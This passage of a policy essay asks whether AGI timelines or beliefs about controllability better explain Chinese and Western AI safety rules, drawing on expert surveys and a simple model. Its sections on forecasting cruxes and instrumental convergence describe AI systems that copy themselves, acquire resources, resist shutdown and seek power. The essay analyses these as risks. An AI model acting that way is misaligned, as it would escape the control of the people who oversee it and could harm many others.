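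China has fewer advanced chips but a large manufacturing base, and many of its researchers expect AGI to require experience of the physical world. In their version of self-improvement, a model learns from images and other inputs as well as text. A "world model" predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action, a robot carries out the action, and the result becomes training data for the next cycle. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that a fixed dataset cannot sustain this process because it contains only what people have already expressed. Qian expects each physical cycle to take far longer than one that runs in software.

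The chip shortage gives Chinese researchers a reason to prefer this theory. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites practitioners who put Huawei's AI chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on foreign hardware, accessed through offshore partners. The shortage is a severe handicap if software alone leads to AGI, but if robots and factory data matter more, China's manufacturing becomes an advantage and its chipmakers have time to catch up. Qian suggests that these incentives helped the slower-timeline theory spread.

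This would reverse part of the link between forecasts and rules. A shortage of chips could lead researchers to expect AGI later, and it could separately lead officials to promote the models they have and spare developers costly safety duties. Write R for a country's resources and political system, T for its experts' timelines and S for its safety rules. If R shapes both T and S, and T has no effect of its own, then T and S will still be correlated, but

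P(S | T, R) = P(S | R).

If political systems and national resources set the safety rules, then among places with the same resources and political system, knowing experts' forecasts would not help predict the rules. Comparing China with the United States cannot test this, because the two countries differ in resources, political system and experts' forecasts. Comparing Chinese experts with one another, or China with itself over time, is more useful.

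Andrew Yao and Bowen Zhou both advocate more safety research and think that AI must interact with the physical world to reach AGI. Chip scarcity and this belief evidently do not prevent Chinese scientists from worrying about frontier risks, even if those factors make the state less likely to act.

The theory also predates the chip shortage. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University pioneered Chinese research on AI with physical bodies in the 1980s, long before American export controls. Qian accepts that scarcity, government priorities and sincere belief probably developed together. American expectations may have other sources too. Jordan Schneider, editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction about life after AGI had deeply influenced the people building AI in the West.

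The contrast between the two countries has also weakened. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes a report on recursive self-improvement by researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Qian had already found Chinese companies pursuing it under other names. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. If chip scarcity alone determined how Chinese researchers imagine AGI, their views should not have changed this much while the shortage continued.

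### Unspoken forecasts and missing ones

Politics also affects which forecasts people express. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify research on AGI by presenting it as part of "AI+". In the blog post that Zhang translated, DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu cut short a thought about AI and communism because he feared the censors. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) attributes the debate's quiet to state control and warns against mistaking quiet for consent.

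Predictions of early superintelligence reach Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examines Chinese coverage of four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Many summaries conveyed the urgency but avoided sensitive subjects such as Party control. A researcher who relied on official speeches could therefore mistake Chinese experts' use of approved terms to describe their work for a belief that AGI is far off.

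Chinese leaders may not have an AGI timeline. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans treat every safety incident and every solved mathematical problem as evidence about whether AGI is close. In his view, China's political leaders don't interpret new evidence this way and see AI as a way to improve many industries. If he is right, the forecast explanation has a problem, because leaders who never ask when AGI will arrive can't be basing their rules on a belief that it is far off.

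Sheehan was describing political leaders, but companies may think differently. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, believes Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people think, though he calls himself an outlier for this view. He says these companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A company in that position might expect AGI soon and still spend little on preventing loss of control.

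### What an unchanged system cannot explain

The September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi fits the political explanation. The two governments agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China. Rivalry gives both governments a reason to refuse limits, even if they disagree about how close AGI is.

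The spread of concern about loss of control within China is harder to explain. The Straits Times traces the first explicit scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework to September 2024. Its drafters, working under the CAC's guidance, would not rule out that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents. The newest framework includes a warning that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

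The same party governed China throughout, and the agency behind the content rules also oversaw these documents, so the political system alone cannot explain why the warnings appeared in 2024 and then grew stronger. One possible cause is a change in how leaders saw AI. In a 2024 interview with China Media Project, a researcher said leaders had stopped treating AI governance mainly as a matter of managing public opinion and now saw it as an issue of national power.

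Defenders of the political explanation can best answer by pointing out that officials issued broad warnings about rogue AI but kept their strictest tests for content. On that view, politics determines which warnings become binding duties, even if other causes put them on the agenda. Defenders can also argue that a party intent on controlling information would want to control machines too, but the warnings do little to support this argument, because it could have explained silence about rogue AI just as easily.

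Expert advocacy and government interests both shaped China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A small group of Chinese scientists began raising concerns about AI safety in the late 2010s, and well-connected experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. Singer and colleagues credit these advocates with creating the association and suggest that they may have influenced a speech by Xi, but think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

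The association is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose one to lead the work. Singer and colleagues suggest that one member, an industrial research center under MIIT, may be there to balance the safety researchers. When they published their study in June 2025, the association showed little sign of testing Chinese models itself and imposed no binding requirements on the companies that built them.

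## The case that beliefs about controllability matter more than dates

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't settle whether people could control it. Wen Gao expects AGI to be distant but fears it, while DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu expects rapid progress but worries mainly about monopoly. If beliefs about control matter more than dates, Wen Gao has a stronger reason to want rules on loss of control.

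### A model of what a rule is worth

A simple model shows how dates and beliefs about control combine. It is only illustrative, since nobody has fitted it to the decisions of real governments. Suppose an official is considering a loss-of-control rule. The value of adopting it now is

V = F(H) × q × L × e,

where F(H) is the chance that dangerous AI arrives within the official's planning horizon of H years, q is the chance that people lose control of it if it does, L is the size of the resulting loss, and e is the share of the risk that the rule removes.

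The simplest forecast gives AI the same chance of arriving every year. If the median is m years away, the chance that AI has still not arrived halves every m years, so

F(H) = 1 − 2^(−H/m).

Expert surveys have produced medians as far apart as 2033 and 2050, or 7 and 24 years from now. For an official who plans ten years ahead, F is 0.63 with the 2033 median and 0.25 with the 2050 median, so the earlier date makes the rule 2.5 times as valuable. Raising q from 1 percent to 25 percent makes the rule 25 times as valuable.

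The table multiplies F by q to give the chance of losing control of AI within ten years.

| Chance of arrival within ten years | q = 1% | q = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (median 7 years away) | 0.63% | 15.7% |
| 25% (median 24 years away) | 0.25% | 6.3% |
| 2% (a confident late forecast) | 0.02% | 0.5% |

An official who expects AI in 24 years and doubts people can control it has ten times as much reason to adopt the rule (6.3 percent) as one who expects AI in seven years and thinks control will be easy (0.63 percent).

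Doubling either q or F doubles the value of the rule. Beliefs about control have the larger effect here because they vary more in the example. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, shortening the median from 24 years to 7 raises the value by at most a factor of 24/7, or about 3.4. That factor shrinks as officials look further ahead. Over thirty years, the two forecasts give arrival probabilities of 95 percent and 58 percent, a factor of only 1.6.

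However, this comparison depends heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly chance. That assumption commits a forecaster with a 24-year median to a chance of almost 3 percent that dangerous AI arrives within the next twelve months, which many such forecasters would reject. If the forecaster instead uses a lognormal curve with the same median and an 80 percent range of about 14 to 41 years, the chance of arrival within ten years is about 2 percent. The early forecaster's 63 percent is about 31 times as high, which is a larger difference than the factor of 25 from beliefs about control.

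The probability that people give to the next decade therefore matters more than their median. If someone with a median of 2050 sees a 25 percent chance within ten years, a strong belief that AI is hard to control can easily outweigh the late date. At 2 percent, that belief is not quite enough. The table's last row shows that even with q at 25 percent, the rule is worth slightly less to this person than to the early forecaster who thinks control will be easy.

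### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration" on AI risk, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply worked together to find out why. The 11 "skeptics" had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent in an earlier tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of predicting events. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

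*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and online debate between people skeptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

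The median estimate hardly moved in either group, going from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent among skeptics and from 25 percent to 20 percent among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those credited policymakers' growing response to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Government action had changed those three participants' beliefs about the risk, which is the reverse of the order in the model.

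The skeptics and the concerned group gave powerful AI almost the same chance of arriving by 2100, with medians of 90 and 88 percent. They defined it as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Their estimates of catastrophe still differed by a factor of about 170.

Because 2100 is a distant deadline, this is weaker evidence than it looks that controllability matters more than dates. People who agree about the 77 years to 2100 can still disagree sharply about the next ten. If the yearly chance is constant, medians of 10 and 24 years both imply a probability of roughly 90 percent or more by 2100.

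### The search for an event that would change minds

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for a "crux", an event that would change people's estimates of the risk. They made quick forecasts on 33 of these and longer ones on four. Nearly all were events that could happen by 2030. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out how much each answer should narrow the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

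The best question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20 percent and 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's only to 0.22 percent, widening the gap. If they did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4 percent and Blake's would stay at about 0.2 percent. Weighing both possibilities, the researchers expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the gap, mostly because Yael's estimate would fall if testers did not find the abilities.

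The project tested events before 2030, but nobody asked Blake to suppose that AGI would arrive in 2030 and estimate the risk again. The small effect of the METR question therefore does not show that changing someone's timeline would also have a small effect. One event in the 2020s may reveal little about the rest of the century, and participants never considered what they would think if several surprising events happened together. The METR question was also somewhat vague. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a model would count as avoiding shutdown if it rented computers from several cloud companies and restarted its own copies, or whether it would have to break into secure computing centers, which is much harder.

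Some of the answers come closer to testing the effect of dates. When participants supposed that testers had found those abilities by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose to 1 percent, while the median estimate in the concerned group was 25 percent. The two groups' estimates still differed by a factor of 25 when both imagined the same early danger.

Participants also considered "transformative" economic growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability for this was 43 percent and the skeptics' was 2 percent. If it happened, their median estimates of catastrophe would be 26 percent and 0.5 percent, so agreeing that AI would transform the economy within decades would not bring them close to agreeing about the danger. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a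 higher risk and eight thought it would mean a lower one. Some took it as evidence that powerful systems had become more dangerous, others as evidence that people had learned to control them.

### Dates that still divide the two groups

Rosenberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that timelines were an important source of disagreement, particularly for AI that surpasses people in every relevant field. They asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never". Skeptics expected this displacement to come long after powerful AI because some important tasks would still need people, AI's physical skills would develop more slowly than its mental ones, and society might choose not to deploy it widely.

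The model can be used to estimate how much these dates matter. Measured from 2023, the median date is 22 years away for the concerned group and 427 years away for the skeptics. With a constant yearly chance, these medians imply a 91 percent and a 12 percent chance of displacement by 2100, which differ by a factor of about 8. The groups' estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170, so they must also differ about 21-fold on the chance that displacement leads to catastrophe. That implied chance is about 22 percent for the concerned group and 1 percent for the skeptics. On these figures, dates explain a substantial part of the disagreement, but less than beliefs about what happens after displacement. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it combines median answers to separate questions and assumes a curve that no participant chose.

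Even the 2045 and 2450 medians reflect more than expected dates. Another commenter on the institute's summary asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or humans gradually merging with AI. A skeptic who expects people to stay in charge will answer "2450" or "never" however soon capable AI arrives, so a late timeline may partly reflect confidence in human control.

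The groups were much closer on the chance that AI systems, or people misusing them, would cause something very bad over the next thousand years. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance at 40 percent and the skeptics at 30 percent. But the concerned group gave a 35 percent chance of it happening before 2100, while the skeptics gave 7.6 percent for that period and 20 percent for after 2200. Supporters of the forecast explanation can fairly say that the two groups disagree more about when AI will do great harm than about whether it will.

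The concerned group and the skeptics disagree most about loss of control. The median chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12 percent in the concerned group and 0.02 percent among skeptics, a factor of 600. The medians for people using AI to cause extinction were 0.5 percent and 0.03 percent, a factor of about 17. Skeptics gave a 4 percent chance that human misuse of AI would severely reduce wellbeing by 2100, higher than the concerned group's 2 percent.

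An official who took the skeptics' advice would still expect powerful AI this century, but would have good reason to regulate the misuse of AI products and little reason to worry about systems escaping control. The main hypothesis attributes nearly the same pattern to long timelines.

### Arguments about control

The concerned group relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. A system can do little toward most goals if it is switched off, and it can usually do more with extra money or computing power, so it may resist shutdown and acquire resources without being asked. Some participants added that a system trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a different one in conditions unlike its training.

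Skeptics accepted that this could happen but wanted evidence that it was likely. Several pointed out that deception and violence consume resources and carry risks for whoever uses them. One argued that early systems would be bad at deceiving people and get caught, and another that AI trained on human data would take on human values. The concerned group replied that even limited goals can give a system reasons to seek power. They also expected that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that a safe AI might be unable to stop it because of the limits that made it safe.

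These arguments would apply in 2030 or 2130, but the skeptics' hope that people will notice dangers and fix them in time depends on how fast AI improves. One skeptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. One concerned participant started from a baseline risk of 35 percent and added ten percentage points for a scenario in which testers had found the dangerous abilities by 2030, because timelines would be shorter. For people who reason this way, an early date raises both F and q in the model.

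A person's general outlook may also shape both when they expect advanced AI and how risky they think it is. Skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which favors later dates and a lower risk by 2100. Concerned participants often started from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Such outlooks, like a country's resources, could link forecasts to safety priorities without either causing the other.

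Each group also trusted its own experts. For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25 percent to 6 percent if at least three of five named safety researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question would not change their estimates. A ministry's choice of advisers may therefore largely determine its beliefs about control, and later evidence may do little to change those beliefs.

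### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for similar divisions among a larger group. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

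Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted technical researchers to worry about catastrophe.

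| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers and academics differed by 1.32 points on whether AGI was too far away to worry about and by 1.64 points on whether people could always turn AI off. They differed much less on whether AI would have its own goals or a drive for self-preservation. This is weak evidence that beliefs about control matter more than dates. The statement that AGI is too far away to worry about also combines a forecast with a judgment about priorities, since someone who expects AGI in thirty years might still think it worth worrying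 about now.

Safety researchers made up only 9.3 percent of respondents, or about ten people if all 111 gave their occupation. All nine of their published averages are multiples of one seventh (1.86 is 13/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If so, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise an average by more than half a point. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program that supported Field's research.

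The timeline variable in Field's clusters measures when people thought humanity should build AGI, from "never" to "as fast as possible", rather than when they expected it. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that people can always turn AI off, while those who wanted it never to be built averaged 1.8. Confidence in control thus went with a desire for faster development, as one would expect if beliefs about control shape the policies people favor. But the result cannot show whether people who expect AGI soon are more or less worried than people who expect it late.

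Field suggests that much of the skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. Some 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The adversarial collaboration also casts doubt on this explanation. Its skeptics read about AI risk for weeks and could summarize the concerned group's arguments well, but their median risk estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

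### From a belief about control to a rule

Officials who believe AI will be hard to control may still decide against a rule, because they also consider the rule's drawbacks. Some American officials expect AGI soon and still oppose slowing its development. They may think that AI will be easy to control, that a rule would not work, or that falling behind China would be worse.

A low estimate of the risk can also justify a rule that imposes little burden. If a catastrophe means eight billion deaths, the skeptics' 0.12 percent estimate amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths by 2100. A rule that removed one hundredth of the risk would save 96,000 lives in expectation by that estimate, and 16 million by the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent. Both groups should support a light requirement to test models or report incidents if they think it would work that well. They would be more likely to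 disagree over a long pause in development, because its harm could outweigh saving 96,000 lives but not 16 million. One skeptic thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

The two groups had fairly similar views of how much regulation might help. One of the four questions that participants studied in depth was about AI regulation by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 28 percent without regulation and 18 percent with it, which is about 35 percent lower. The skeptics' estimates were 0.14 percent and 0.10 percent, a difference of about 29 percent. If these figures measured the effect of regulation, the groups would differ greatly on q and hardly at all on e.

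But Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading such answers as causal estimates. A government may pass strict rules because AI has become alarming, so strict rules can be a sign of danger even if they reduce it. That may be why mandatory testing before deployment in the United States made no difference to either group's median estimate.

People who share a concern about AI can disagree widely on the size of the risk. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, concluded that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, MIRI's Nate Soares called the report well reasoned and the number much too low. The 5 percent combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives by 2070 with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which part the two men disagree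 about.

Giving q a single value may also imply more knowledge than anyone has. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance, and illustrates the problem with a partly hidden die. One side has a star, and up to three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET recommends methods that use both the lower number, which it calls "belief", and the upper number, which it calls "plausibility".

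In the model, an official might replace a single q with a range from 1 percent to 25 percent. The value of the rule would then vary by a factor of 25, even with the date of AGI fixed. An official who wants proof of danger before burdening companies will act on the low end, and one who wants proof of safety will act on the high end, so they could write opposite rules from the same evidence and forecast.

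## What surveys show about expected dates in China, Europe and the United States

Surveys give little support to the idea that Chinese rules concentrate on content because Chinese experts expect AGI later than Western ones do. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those educated in North America. A Chinese survey from 2021 found mostly late dates, but also widespread fear of the technology. By 2026, the clearest differences in expected dates were between professional groups, and very little current evidence came from China or Europe.

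### Late dates and widespread fear in China

Between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Beijing researchers Zeng and Sun surveyed people in China about "strong AI", which they defined as AI that can do everything humans can at a human level or better. Their paper, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, reports 1,032 valid responses. They posted the questionnaire publicly and shared it on the messaging app WeChat, so participants were largely self-selected. Only 29 percent worked in AI, about half of them as scholars and half as developers. The survey is therefore a better guide to educated Chinese opinion than to the views of people who advise officials, though it did include 63 invited experts with honors such as fellowships from China's main computing and AI societies.

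Zeng and Sun published no median date, and their account of the answers is not entirely clear. They write in their summary that more participants expected strong AI after 2050, but when discussing the individual answers they write that 2050 was the most popular choice, followed by "after 2120". Either way, few participants expected it soon. Among the experts with honors, only 5 percent thought AI could reach a human level by 2030.

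They also concluded that Chinese participants expected strong AI later than scholars abroad did, but the comparison is weak. They cite a foreign survey in which, by their account, 90 percent of AI scholars put the date at around 2109. They compare this with the 89 percent of their own participants who chose "after 2120" or any earlier option. That figure includes everyone who picked a date, even 2050, so it mainly shows that about 11 percent picked none, presumably because those participants thought strong AI would never arrive.

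About 68 percent of participants thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77 percent thought people should develop it anyway. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views (68 + 77 − 100). The experts with honors were slightly more likely than the rest to hold each view. When participants described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned that strong AI might be uncontrollable.

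This fits poorly with the forecast explanation, because a group that mostly expected strong AI to be decades away was already worried about losing control of it. But the survey did not measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was or how urgently they thought anyone should act. Someone could answer "yes" to the question about existential risk and still think the government had more pressing problems.

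### Earlier dates among researchers educated in Asia

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading international machine learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper calls "high-level machine intelligence". Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years, or by 2061.

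Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50 percent chance within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave the same chance within 74 years. The gap was wider still between the two largest national groups, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Seniority and number of citations did not predict researchers' dates.

These figures group respondents by where they studied as undergraduates, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working on other continents. A graduate of a Beijing university employed in California would count as Asian. The result may therefore reflect education or who emigrates, and it cannot show what researchers at laboratories in China believed.

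Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over particular jobs. The table gives respondents' estimates, in years from 2016, of when the chance of this would reach 50 percent.

| Job | Educated in Europe | Educated in North America | Educated in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
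| All jobs | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Respondents educated in Asia gave the earliest date for every milestone except the replacement of AI researchers, for which those educated in Europe gave a date 29 years earlier, so which region has the "shorter timeline" depends on the milestone. The exception matters because automating AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, and so to a sudden loss of control. The answers are also noisy. The group educated in Asia expected machines to replace AI researchers five years after replacing everyone, which is impossible.

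The difference between Asia and North America appeared again in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Those educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. The 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America alone, so the two figures do not show that the gap shrank.

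Respondents educated in Asia expected earlier dates than the others but did not consider catastrophe more likely. In 2023 the median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent whether respondents were educated in Asia, North America or elsewhere. Those educated in Asia gave a somewhat higher probability of an extremely good outcome, 15 percent compared with 10 percent.

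China's chatbot standard does not cover loss of control. If these researchers were typical of the people who advise governments, and if dates alone determined rules, China should have led the world in rules on that risk.

### Wording can matter more than geography

The 2023 survey also shows how easily two surveys that word a question differently can produce a false difference between countries. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. The median answer was 2047 for tasks, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and 2116 for occupations. The two answers should be close, since an occupation consists of tasks.

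Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the task and occupation questions were 69 years apart. Before answering the occupation question, people considered four jobs and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys.

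A subtler change in the question also had a large effect on the answers. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example the number of years until a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. Logically, both methods measure points on the same curve, but the first put the 50 percent point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

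Both effects are larger than the 11-year regional difference. If a Chinese institute asked about occupations and an American one asked about tasks, the Chinese experts would seem to expect AGI about seventy years later than the Americans, even if both groups held the same beliefs. A policy analyst could then explain China's rules by a difference in timelines that did not exist.

Even if the surveys used the same wording, who answers could still skew the results. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field, and that even real experts have no track record of predicting AGI. In the 2023 survey, people in Asia were also somewhat less likely than average to respond.

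### Expected dates in 2026

The most careful recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers answer repeated surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

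The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the one in five chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Including it gives

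P(by 2039) ≈ 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent,

P(by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.50 = 40 percent,

P(by 2065) ≈ 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent.

The overall chance of AGI reaches one half only in the late 2050s. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that experts on the panel think AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2050. The date may be later partly because the question asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and they could easily take a few years to agree about a system already on sale.

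The panel may also underestimate how fast AI is progressing. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

People who work on preventing AI catastrophes expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, were asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of AGI. Their median answer was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. They used a demanding definition of AGI, AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Some said they would have given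 earlier dates for computer work alone. These early dates fit the idea that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on controlling it.

Their answers about resources are the most direct support for the forecast explanation in any of these surveys. The organizers asked whether the field should devote more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by AI with the wrong goals scored −0.14 on average. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward devoting more resources to it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially toward devoting fewer. The forecast explanation predicts this pattern, which appeared among people who otherwise had much in common.

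The attendees' clearest preference was for more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. This work scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more of it, though some had read memos promoting it before they answered. They did not want to move the money to banned content or faulty products. The question was about changes to current spending, so a person could think misaligned AI the greatest danger and still want less money for it because others already fund it well. Attendees who expected earlier dates tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates accounted for about 6 percent of the variation.

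American national security professionals expect similar dates but have different priorities. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Most were current or former government employees, with a median of ten years' service. The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. Respondents gave a median chance of 33 percent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

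The respondents expected AGI within six years and saw a one in three chance of losing control of AI. Yet 72 percent ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to national security, and 51 percent ranked automated disinformation there. Only 39 percent chose the gradual surrender of human agency to AI, the closest option to loss of control. If their forecasts had set their priorities, loss of control should have come first. Their job is to protect the country from hostile governments and groups, which may explain the ranking better than their expected dates do.

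They may also have imagined AI outside human control as something milder than a catastrophe. Most gave AI less than a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority gave it less than a 1 percent chance of driving humanity extinct within fifty years. Twenty said AGI would never lead to superintelligence. Expecting AGI but not superintelligence is evidently not unusual in Washington, though one observer had described it as typical of Chinese AI companies.

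The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so people who already cared about AI risk were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

| Group | What counted as AGI | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Outperforms top professionals at non-physical work, on sale at limited cost | 2050, if it comes by 2100 |
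| LEAP superforecasters | Same as for LEAP experts | 2047, if it comes by 2100 |
| AI safety leaders | Could do over 90 percent of jobs, physical ones included | 2033 |
| US national security professionals | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |

A government that plans ten years ahead would get very different estimates from these groups. The LEAP experts' answers imply a little under a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while most of the safety leaders put the chance above 50 percent. Differences in wording could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, because the safety leaders' definition of AGI was harder to meet in one important respect and they still gave much earlier dates.

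### Little current evidence from Europe or China

Surveys from 2025 or 2026 of when Chinese or European experts expect AGI are hard to find, at least in English. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a panel of 272 international experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025, but they rated harm and responsibility, not the arrival of AGI.

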